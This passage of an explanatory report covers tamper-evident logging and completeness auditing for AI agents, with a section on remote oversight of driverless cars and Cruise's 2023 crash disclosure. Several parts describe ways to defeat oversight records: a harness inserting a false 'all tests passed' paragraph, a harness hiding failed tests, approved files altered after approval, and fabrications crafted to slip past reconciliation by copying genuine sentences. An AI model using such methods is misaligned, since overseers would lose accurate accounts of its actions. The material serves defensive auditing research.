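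The auditor also needs to know that today's log extends yesterday's rather than replacing it. Suppose yesterday's root, R, covered four entries and today's covers eight. If the right half of today's tree has root S, today's root should equal H(R,S). The firm sends S as a consistency proof, and the auditor checks that combining it with the R already in York gives today's root. If someone altered entry 2 overnight, the firm can't find an S that makes H(R,S) equal today's root. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes, but in Crosby and Wallach's tests the proof never exceeded about 2,500 bytes, even between checkpoints two million events apart.

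Public logs of website certificates, the files used to verify a site's identity, already work this way. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who holds a signed timestamp from a log can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the log contains the entry. If the log's operator can't supply one, that is evidence that the log isn't working correctly. A payments firm that made the same promise to its suppliers could no longer excuse a missing entry by saying it had been lost.

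### A recorder built for agents

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined these methods in a prototype for AI agents. Each entry has eight parts, including the action the model proposed, any human approval, what the software executed, and the effect. They left out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The recorder chains the entries, gathers every 100 into a Merkle tree, links each tree's root to the previous one, and posts the result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

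The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, although the paper's abstract presents the full 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes as the increase. Every hundredth event took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to build the tree and sign a transaction. That delay would be negligible for an agent waiting for a bank to respond, and a working system could do the posting in the background.

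Most of these measurements come from synthetic workloads on one computer. The only real data came from five runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total and no approvals or delegated tasks. To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. Adding the trees made changes to the last entry detectable too, and there were no false alarms.

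These edits must have left the later hashes unchanged, because a rebuilt chain would have passed. The perfect score therefore applies only to an editor who doesn't recompute those hashes. In a test closer to what a determined insider might do, the researchers recorded a second, internally valid version of the history. Neither the chain nor the trees detected it at any of the ten positions, but comparing it with the roots on the blockchain exposed it every time. The comparison worked because those roots were outside the operator's control, so a copy in an auditor's office should have worked equally well.

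The structured entries also made the log easier to search. A text search of the plain log for the guardrail check behind a harmful action returned 79 matches, one of which was right, while a search by field returned only the right one. This comparison somewhat overstates the recorder's advantage, since a mature logging product would also have searchable fields.

### A public ledger or an independent witness

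A blockchain is useful because the parties needn't agree in advance on whom to trust. If one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the task results in a loss, the companies may reject each other's logs, and they may never have chosen a neutral party to hold checkpoints. A commitment on a public ledger also survives if the firm that made it goes out of business. Fees are low on some networks built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues project $2.30 for 100,000 events there, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

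The alternative is to send each checkpoint to a witness that keeps it, such as the auditor in York or a commercial timestamping service. An hourly 32-byte hash adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year, which would fit in an email attachment. A witness might lose the checkpoints or side with the firm, but it is much less likely that two witnesses with different interests, such as the auditor and the bank, would both do so.

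A ledger still leaves the firm's records partly dependent on other people for checking. An outsider has to know which account on the ledger belongs to the firm and has to get the log entries elsewhere, since the ledger holds only hashes. Someone also has to watch that the checkpoints arrive on time, because the firm could delay posting while it rewrites recent entries. If the Leeds agent makes 10,000 payments a month and each generates five events, a batch of 100 events takes about an hour and a half to fill even at a steady rate, so posting checkpoints on a timetable would be better than using a fixed batch size.

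Anyone willing to do that watching could receive the checkpoints directly. A ledger makes most sense for disputes between strangers, while a firm with a regular auditor is probably better off with a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler arrangements may be preferable when the parties have already agreed on one. They didn't test any alternatives, so their results can't show that a ledger detects more changes.

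### False and missing entries

All these methods protect an entry only after it is written. If the harness records that a manager approved a payment when nobody did, the chain preserves the false entry just as it would a true one. In one experiment, false records still passed their hash check. Checkpoints and forward integrity can protect entries written before an intruder takes over the machine, but a valid hash doesn't show that entries written afterward are true.

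A chain also doesn't help with the unlogged payment in Zhao's proof, because a payment that bypasses the harness never enters the chain and so leaves no gap in it. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest running the recorder on protected hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that a firm couldn't quietly switch the recording off, but a payment made by another route would still be missing from the record.

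## Finding what a record leaves out

Because a hash chain can't reveal a payment that was never logged, the overseers in Bristol need another way to find out whether the log is complete. They need far more evidence to show that the agent never broke a rule than to show that it broke one once.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao considers claims that every action in a given period met a given policy, such as "every payment in March had a manager's approval". An audit can reach three verdicts. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one payment broke the policy. It is "supported" if every recorded payment met the policy and there is evidence that the records include every payment. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the missing record.

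The unlogged payment *c* is an example of a general lemma. If the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it is false, a rule that uses only those records and is never wrong must return "undecidable".

A single unapproved payment is enough to contradict the claim. Suppose the bank's records show that the agent paid £9,000 on 12 March, but the server that stores approvals has none for that payment. If the server's log is complete for the period, the claim is false, however many other records are missing. Otherwise, the payment may have been approved without the approval appearing in the log.

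A claim that no forbidden payment occurred is harder to support, because a log of 9,999 approved payments could omit another one. Zhao proves that if a forbidden payment could have happened without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by an outsider don't change this, since they cover only the entries that the firm submitted. Financial auditors have long dealt with this by starting from outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, and looking for the matching entry in the company's books.

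The proofs use a simplified model in which the firm's team may leave actions out but never invents any, and independent records are always accurate. Real systems don't always meet these assumptions. Without them, a claim would be no easier to support, but an apparent contradiction would be less conclusive, because a faulty server could lose the record of an approval that a manager really gave.

### Four emails and three log entries

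Zhao considers a firm whose document agent summarises a folder of files and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check this claim as stated, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email went out. The evidence is the agent's own log, an authorisation server's record of approvals, and a record of deliveries from the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through.

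The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log didn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no approval for the fourth email, but the verdict is "undecidable" because the claim covers only emails the agent sent. If the gateway had recorded which program submitted each email, that record could have shown whether the agent sent this one.

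A different email, sent to a press address, is still enough to contradict the claim about the whole of March, provided that the authorisation server's log is complete for the relevant time. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's log contains no approval for the email.

Zhao invented the case as a teaching example, ran no agent, and did not test the method. Researchers could test it by taking complete records that contain known violations, deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. The proofs establish when support is impossible, but not whether auditors working from messy records would apply the rules correctly or how long they would take.

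### What an approval covers

The agent's own software entered the confirmation in the press email. That entry shows at most that someone using a particular account clicked a button, so another system has to record approvals too.

That record also has to include the action's arguments, such as the amount and account number of a payment. A manager who approves "pay Hartley's March invoice" at 10:00 has not approved sending £8,400 to a new account number at 10:05. Zhao proves that if the policy requires a person to approve the account number, but the independent records leave it out, no sound rule can support the claim that every payment complied.

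Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found this weakness in a working gate that checks commands before an agent runs them. The original version compared the approval with a description of the intended action but didn't check the file that would run. An attacker could get a harmless file approved and then change its contents. In an end-to-end test of seven such changes, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to a hash of the file's bytes and checked the hash again just before execution, and none of the seven altered files ran. Across a broader set of 31 attacks on approvals, this check raised the share blocked from 61% to 90%.

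The gate also let some approvals be used more than once, until Jing made each one expire after a single use. These are small tests by one researcher, but in Leeds the same fault might let one approval for £8,400 release two payments.

A single approval can cover the exact details of several payments. In Zhao's email policy, one approval can list several documents for the same recipient. A manager in Leeds could similarly approve a list of 30 payments, with the payee, account and amount for each, and the payment software could refuse any payment that isn't on the list. The record would show what the manager approved, but not whether the manager read the list.

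### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Reviewers can find some of a log's gaps by checking the log itself. If the harness numbers its entries and the copy in Bristol goes from 4,017 to 4,019, entry 4,018 is missing. Sequence numbers help reviewers detect entries lost on the way to Bristol and entries that someone deleted without renumbering the rest.

Sequence numbers can reveal an unlogged payment only if that payment received a number, so it matters which system assigns them. All payments might pass through a gateway, a separate program between the harness and the bank. If the gateway numbers each payment and the harness copies the number into its log, an unlogged payment leaves a gap in the log's numbering. If the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry, an unlogged payment never gets a number, so there is no gap.

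Missing entries at the end of the log don't leave a gap either. If the last entry in Bristol is 4,018, the agent may have finished its work or the connection may have failed. A heartbeat is a short message a system sends at fixed intervals to show it is still running, and it is more useful if it includes the latest sequence number. If a heartbeat arrives with the number 4,025, the staff know they are missing seven entries. If none arrives for several minutes, they know they can't rely on the feed and can hold payments until it returns.

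A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is working. The harness could send one every minute while the link between its payment tool and its log is broken. The firm can check the whole path by sending a penny to one of its own accounts every hour and confirming that the payment appears in the log.

Logs also lose entries when several programs write to them at once. Jing's gate had a complete set of records for every action when the tests ran in sequence. When two programs wrote at once, 9.66% of records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight. Some surviving lines were malformed, and the software that read the log skipped them without a warning. Jing fixed the losses with a file lock, which makes programs take turns. No records disappeared in five repetitions at each number of programs, up to eight, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

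An agent that hands invoices to eight sub-agents could have the same problem, and a test with one invoice at a time wouldn't reveal it. The firm should therefore test the log at the highest load it expects and number each sub-agent's entries separately, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbering. Writing the log entry before sending the payment also helps. If the machine crashes between the two steps, the log contains a request with no payment, which is easy to investigate, whereas the opposite order would leave a payment with no entry.

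### Records that only the harness writes

Sequence numbers and heartbeats usually come from the firm's own software, so an outsider still has to trust the firm. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can check the record of it. The paper first examines the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including widely used coding tools such as OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. One of these adds a checksum, which the framework also computes. The other thirteen keep no such log.

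An AI model made these judgments and had to cite a file and line of code for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. People who rechecked the disputed verdict sided with the first model, but nobody rechecked the other fifteen. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and couldn't cover whatever a particular firm adds around a framework. The Leeds firm is in a better position than the audit might suggest, since its bank keeps records of payments anyway.

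Dai and colleagues then modified a harness called aider so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that all the software tests had passed. The harness kept a hash chain over its own record, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call in each reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent, or 9%. The gaps affected 19 of the runs. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls alongside others, and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The remaining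 two are unexplained.

SWE-agent refused at least 35 of these calls, so most of the gaps concern actions the model attempted but did not carry out. Attempts can still matter a great deal to an overseer. If the Leeds agent tried three times to pay a blocked account before it gave up, the staff in Bristol would want to know. The saved records looked complete and orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate record outside the harness.

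### Whether careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reader could spot a false record without outside evidence. They took 115 records from coding tasks and made a copy of each with one entry removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Three AI models and a panel of twenty volunteers then judged the versions one at a time.

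| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it wrongly flagged two in five clean records. If 10 records in 1,000 had alterations, Gemini would flag eight or nine of them, along with more than 400 clean ones. Claude would flag about five, along with roughly 50 clean ones. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional auditors might do better. The alterations were designed to be fairly subtle, so a careless forger would be easier to catch.

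Omissions were especially hard to notice, and neither Claude nor DeepSeek could tell an incomplete record from an honest one to any useful degree. When asked directly whether records from aider were faithful accounts of the runs, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones.

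Claude flagged all 14 records with the invented paragraph when asked about faithfulness. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time. A more capable model might catch more inventions and rewrites, because they can conflict with the rest of the record. If an omission leaves the remaining entries consistent, even a perfect reader can't detect it from the record alone.

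These records were still useful for diagnosis. With the harness's record, the three models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. But the models overestimated how well their evidence supported their answers. Claude labelled 87% of its citations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, when the true share was 69%. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. A firm that uses a model to review its logs should therefore have ordinary software, not the model, label each entry with the system that wrote it.

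### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built one for coding agents. Every harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on the computer, so their ledger records every request to the model and every reply, as well as every program that starts and every file that changes.

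They then reconciled the two records by comparing them in both directions. The harness omitted any entry that appears only in the ledger, and fabricated or rewrote any entry that appears only in its own record. The comparison takes only about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each record format.

The staff in Bristol could do the same with the log and the bank's records, matching payments by reference number and then comparing the amounts and account numbers. Comparing the number of entries isn't enough, because one missing entry and one invented entry would still leave 41 on each side. A payment sent just before midnight may appear in the bank's records the next day, so the staff should wait a short time before treating an unmatched entry as an error. The bank should also send its records straight to Bristol, because they are no longer independent if they pass through the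 harness first.

Dai and colleagues tested reconciliation under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| False records that aider wrote during runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies, with the original available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Records from a new model, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
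| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the test with originals available, 15 of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent's records, where the researchers had run the comparison in only one direction. Some entries in the new model's records caused false alarms because they legitimately had no counterpart in the ledger. For example, the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic doesn't contain it. The researchers had exempted such output in one record format beforehand and extended the exemption to two others after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the check flagged 37 of 115 clean records. With the later exemptions added, it flagged one, but by then they had fitted the rules partly to the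 data.

The runs with GPT-5.5 are better evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The check reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of those clean records, but SWE-agent had really dropped those calls. The check also flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were not too lax to flag a mismatch.

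The samples are small. If the runs are independent, finding no false alarms in 84 records is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 runs a month could have to investigate about 350 false alarms a month, so it would need a larger trial of its own before relying on the check.

### Ways to defeat the check

Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add fabrications that the check would miss. Of its 100 attempts, the 65 that used new wording all failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed because the check only tested whether the ledger contained the text. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but raised two false alarms among 21 clean records from one harness. A payments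 firm needs the same rule, since otherwise one bank payment of £8,400 could match two log entries.

The problem is more serious when the harness also gives the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers used a harness that changed any failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The model's messages then repeated the false result, so the ledger of model traffic contained it too. But the ledger also included exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, which differ between failed and successful tests. Checking these codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed test to hide, and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. For payments, the equivalent is to check the bank statement as well as the messages between the agent and the bank's software.

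The check doesn't read the prompts that the harness writes, so it would miss anything invented there. The ledger has only an exit code for a run's last tool output, which can't show whether someone changed the text. All the tests involved coding tasks of seven minutes or less, and the researchers made most of the alterations themselves, one per record. An agent that works for days, or a dishonest operator with time to study the rules, could be harder to check.

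The design also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the ledger. In Leeds this would be the firm, which is a problem if the firm is being audited. The model's provider may keep its own copy of each exchange, which an auditor could check against the ledger. On three of the harnesses, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. On the other two, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. The provider's copies also show only what the model and the harness sent each other, so an auditor would still need the bank's records to know which payments went through.

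### Estimating what both records missed

Reconciliation finds events that appear in one record but not the other. Capture-recapture estimates how many events, if any, are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

Suppose the Leeds log has 900 entries for a month, the gateway has 950, and 880 of them match. Between them, the two records contain 900 + 950 − 880 = 970 different payments. The log includes 880 of the gateway's 950 payments, or 92.6%. If it also includes 92.6% of all payments, the total is

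N = 900 × 950 / 880 ≈ 972

So about two payments are probably missing from both records. The gateway has 880 of the log's 900 entries, so the same reasoning gives it a capture rate of 97.8%.

This only works if being missing from one record doesn't make a payment more likely to be missing from the other. Suppose another 50 payments went out through the bank's website, which bypasses both the harness and the gateway. The true total would be about 1,022, but the three counts wouldn't change, so the estimate would still be 972. By Zhao's lemma, no formula based only on these two records can detect the 50 payments, because the records are the same whether or not the payments happened.

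Heavy load can have a similar effect. Suppose there are 1,000 payments, with 800 in quiet hours and 200 in busy ones. Each record captures 99% of payments in quiet hours but only 50% in busy hours, and the two records miss payments independently within each period. Each record then has 892 entries, and about 834 match. The estimated total is 892² / 834, or about 954 instead of 1,000. This implies that about four payments are missing from both records, while the real number is about 50. If the firm estimates the busy hours separately, it gets 100 × 100 / 50 = 200, which is correct. It therefore makes sense to split the data by time of day, type of payment and anything else that might affect both records.

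False entries cause errors in the other direction. In the original example, the log has 20 entries that the gateway lacks. If all 20 are false, the log contains only 880 real payments, the gateway has all of them, and the estimate falls from 972 to 950. Failed matches also inflate the estimate. If typing errors in the reference numbers prevented 40 of the 880 matches, the estimate would be 900 × 950 / 840, or about 1,018. The firm should therefore investigate unmatched entries before making an estimate.

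A high estimate is a good reason to look for a fault in the logging, but a low one is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because blind spots shared by both records lower the estimate. If the two records matched perfectly, the formula would estimate zero missing payments whether or not there was a third route.

### Actions that reach neither record

Records can't rule out a route that bypasses all of them, so the firm has to close off any unrecorded routes. In the main GPT-5.5 tests, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was the program that recorded model traffic. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. In Leeds, the firm could remove the agent's own bank login so that only the gateway could send instructions to the bank.

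Another approach is to block any result that arrives without a record. *Agentic process evidence* proposes this for software changes because each way of capturing an agent's activity covers only the calls that reach it, so a session that bypasses the recorder leaves no record. A separate gate would refuse to release a change unless it came with a signed record that passed the required checks. The proposal, from the software company JFrog, describes the components but reports no results from using them. The signature wouldn't show that the record included every session that contributed to the change.

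For payments, the bank could apply a similar rule and reject any instruction without a valid approval. The account balance is a further check, because the opening balance plus receipts, minus recorded payments and bank charges, should equal the closing balance. An unrecorded payment of £9,000 would leave a £9,000 difference, even if it bypassed both the harness and the gateway. Emails and copied files have no equivalent check. An agent can send the same document to ten people and still have it, so the firm has to rely on controlling every route by which a document could leave.

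## Delay, lost connections and missing video in remotely assisted driving

Even complete data can reach an overseer too late, or not at all. Companies that run driverless cars face this problem constantly, because a car keeps moving while its data are in transit. In one well-documented failure, a car's cameras recorded a 2023 crash in San Francisco, but federal regulators missed the most important part when the company showed them the video.

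### Driving, advising and monitoring

People who oversee a driverless car remotely may do any of three jobs. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant advises a car that drives itself, for instance by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry. A fleet monitor watches where the cars are and sends help when one gets stuck. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January text of rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April, distinguishes the first two jobs by whether the person controls the car in real time. An assistant may give the car a new goal or tell it to stop, but someone who steers or brakes is a remote driver.

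The remote driver needs video of the road ahead and to the sides, along with the car's speed, all with little delay. The remote assistant needs the car's query, pictures of the scene and its proposed path. Pictures a second old may be good enough if they show a parked lorry, but not if a cyclist is coming round it. A fleet monitor can manage with each car's position, fault codes and connection status, updated every few seconds.

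The same person may do more than one of these jobs. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. Tesla replied that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A company that allows this needs a connection good enough for driving, even if its staff mostly give advice.

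### How far a car travels before a command acts

Delay builds up in stages. The camera captures a frame, a computer compresses it, a mobile network carries it, and another computer decodes and displays it. Once the person has reacted, the command has to travel back and the brakes have to respond. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second, so a total delay of 0.3 seconds, leaving out the person's reaction, means

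distance = 13.9 m/s × 0.3 s ≈ 4.2 m

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres during a 0.3-second delay. If the remote operator then takes one second to react, the car travels 18 metres in total before it starts to brake, and hard braking takes another 14 metres. At 10 mph (16 km/h), the car would travel about 6 metres before braking and stop within another 1.5 metres. Cutting the delay to 0.1 seconds at 50 km/h would save less than 3 metres, so a low speed limit shortens the stopping distance far more than a faster network does.

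The average delay can hide the longest delays. Suppose most video frames take 100 milliseconds (ms) to arrive and a few take 500 ms. The display can show each frame as soon as it arrives, which makes the picture stutter, or hold every frame until it is 500 ms old, which makes the picture smooth but always half a second behind. Some frames never arrive, and at 30 frames a second, losing ten in a row freezes the picture for a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. A frozen picture of an empty road looks the same as a live one, so the display should show how old the picture is.

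The cameras also limit what the person can see. More cameras help only if the person looks at the right view. The full video of the San Francisco crash combined nine camera views, and the crucial movement was visible in a pane on the left.

### How much delay people can handle

Stefan Neumeier and colleagues tested remote driving with 28 people in a simulator in 2019. Driving was already worse at a delay of about 300 ms, although varying the delay didn't consistently make it worse. Participants faced no risk of injury in the simulator, and trained remote drivers might cope better, so 300 ms is a rough guide at most.

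It is a poor guide to remote assistance, where the car does its own steering and braking. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay makes assistance dangerous. The companies gave these figures for the delay in one direction:

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not stated |
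| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's office concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. That seems fair, but the companies may not all have measured the same thing. Delay measured over the network alone would be lower than delay measured from the camera to the screen.

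Waymo argued that distance matters less than the quality of the network. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 55 ms to travel the roughly 11,000 km between California and the Philippines, where Waymo's overseas staff work. Distance could therefore explain about half of the extra 100 ms, and more if the cables take an indirect route. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that extra 100 ms. This would matter to a remote driver, but probably not to someone advising a car that has already stopped.

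All seven companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality, even if the adviser's picture was out of date. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether delay contributed but has no evidence that it did. Whatever the cause, the case exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance, because cars request help when their software is uncertain, which is also when it is least able to recognise a wrong answer.

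### What the car does when the link fails

A self-driving car can continue without a connection until it meets a situation it can't handle. A remotely driven car loses its driver when the link fails, and the last command it received may have been to keep going, so it needs enough onboard software to stop by itself.

The car first has to determine that the link has failed. Suppose it expects a message every 100 ms and treats the link as lost after three are missing. At 50 km/h, it travels about 4 metres in that time, or about 28 metres if it waits two seconds. A shorter wait reduces this distance, but a brief dropout could then stop the car in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

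The car should then reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. California defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach it by pulling over if they can't contact remote staff in time. Markey's office takes this as an admission that the cars rely on those staff. This is only a partial admission, because a car that can always stop safely needs staff to finish the trip but not to avoid a crash.

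Stopping has its own risks, though. A car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance, and one that pulls over has to move through traffic or past someone lying in the road. An AI agent that loses contact halfway through a batch of payments has a milder version of the problem, because stopping leaves some suppliers unpaid.

California requires companies to describe their backups for a lost or degraded link, and how many people would respond, from where and how quickly. It also requires remote staff to be able to stop a car in its current path and keep it there, which they can't do if the link is down. The written plan therefore needs a practical test. *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Scherwey, 2026) describes Swiss requirements covering network failures and faulty sensors. Engineers checked these requirements partly through trials on a test track.

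### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines. A US team deals with collisions and the police.

It is hard to judge whether 70 people are enough, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. But 70 people can provide at most 4,200 minutes of help an hour, or 1.4 minutes per car if all 3,000 cars are out. If each request takes one minute, the average car can receive help at most 1.4 times an hour, and the true figure could be far lower.

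An average also assumes that requests are spread out, so staffing based on one can fail when a single event affects the whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. If a tenth of Waymo's 3,000 cars sent requests at the same time and each request took two minutes to handle, 70 people would need almost nine minutes to deal with them all.

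The reports required by California's new rules won't show how often driverless cars ask for help. Companies must report each time a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, along with how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They don't have to report a stop if a remote assistant gets the car moving with advice alone. The state also no longer requires reports of disengagements, when the self-driving system switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says those reports included precautionary and routine cases and gave little insight into safety. That may be true, but regulators still need some measure of how much the cars depend on people.

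### What Cruise's car recorded

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They traced how the information moved:

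| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash happens |
| Within seconds | The car generates a computerised recording of its path for remote staff in Arizona |
| Within minutes | Cruise has a 14-second video, which ends before the dragging |
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video that shows the dragging is ready, but nobody gets a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | A director works out from the Arizona data that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath |
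| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the 45-second video |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the 45-second video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report, which omits the dragging |

The car captured the movement and the data reached Arizona almost immediately, but more than six hours passed before anyone told the wider company what it meant. Some of the remote staff may have noticed earlier. In Cruise's own interviews about a week later, one recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't confirm this because one declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

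The remote staff probably couldn't have prevented the dragging. According to Cruise's notes, an NHTSA official put the car's speed at about 7.5 mph. If the car sped up steadily to that speed and then slowed steadily to a stop, it covered the 20 feet in under four seconds. In that time, a remote worker in Arizona would have had to receive the picture, understand that a person was under the car, and send a command. Only the car's own software could reliably have kept it still. Cruise later recalled its fleet to change the collision-detection software, which had mistaken the impact for a side collision and made the car pull over.

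Some of the six-hour delay came from how Cruise handled its files. The system finished processing the 45-second video at 2:14 a.m. but alerted staff only after it uploaded all of the car's other data, four hours later. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, and those pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but it did not record who viewed which photograph. Managers were focused on news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the first collision.

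### Video over a poor connection

By the time Cruise met NHTSA, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who gave the briefing. In a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the full video and answer questions, because it thought the video would need no explanation.

The director of systems integrity played the video two or three times over a video call from his home computer. The picture kept freezing, or going black or white. At least once he paused after the first impact to take questions and never restarted. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Two of the regulators remarked that the video was worth a thousand words, so they apparently didn't realise what they had missed.

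Quinn Emanuel concluded that connection trouble probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly in three of that day's meetings. The city's police, fire and transport agencies saw it without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The lawyers couldn't establish which version Cruise had shown the California DMV, even with a forensic review of its computers.

A video that stops early leaves no visible gap, like a log with its last entries missing. Cruise could have told the regulators beforehand that the video lasted 45 seconds and that the car moved after the impact. It could also have sent the file before the call and kept an exact copy of what it showed them. The best safeguard would have been a written summary saying that a woman was trapped under the car, since even a poor connection can transmit a sentence of text.

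### Reports that left out the dragging

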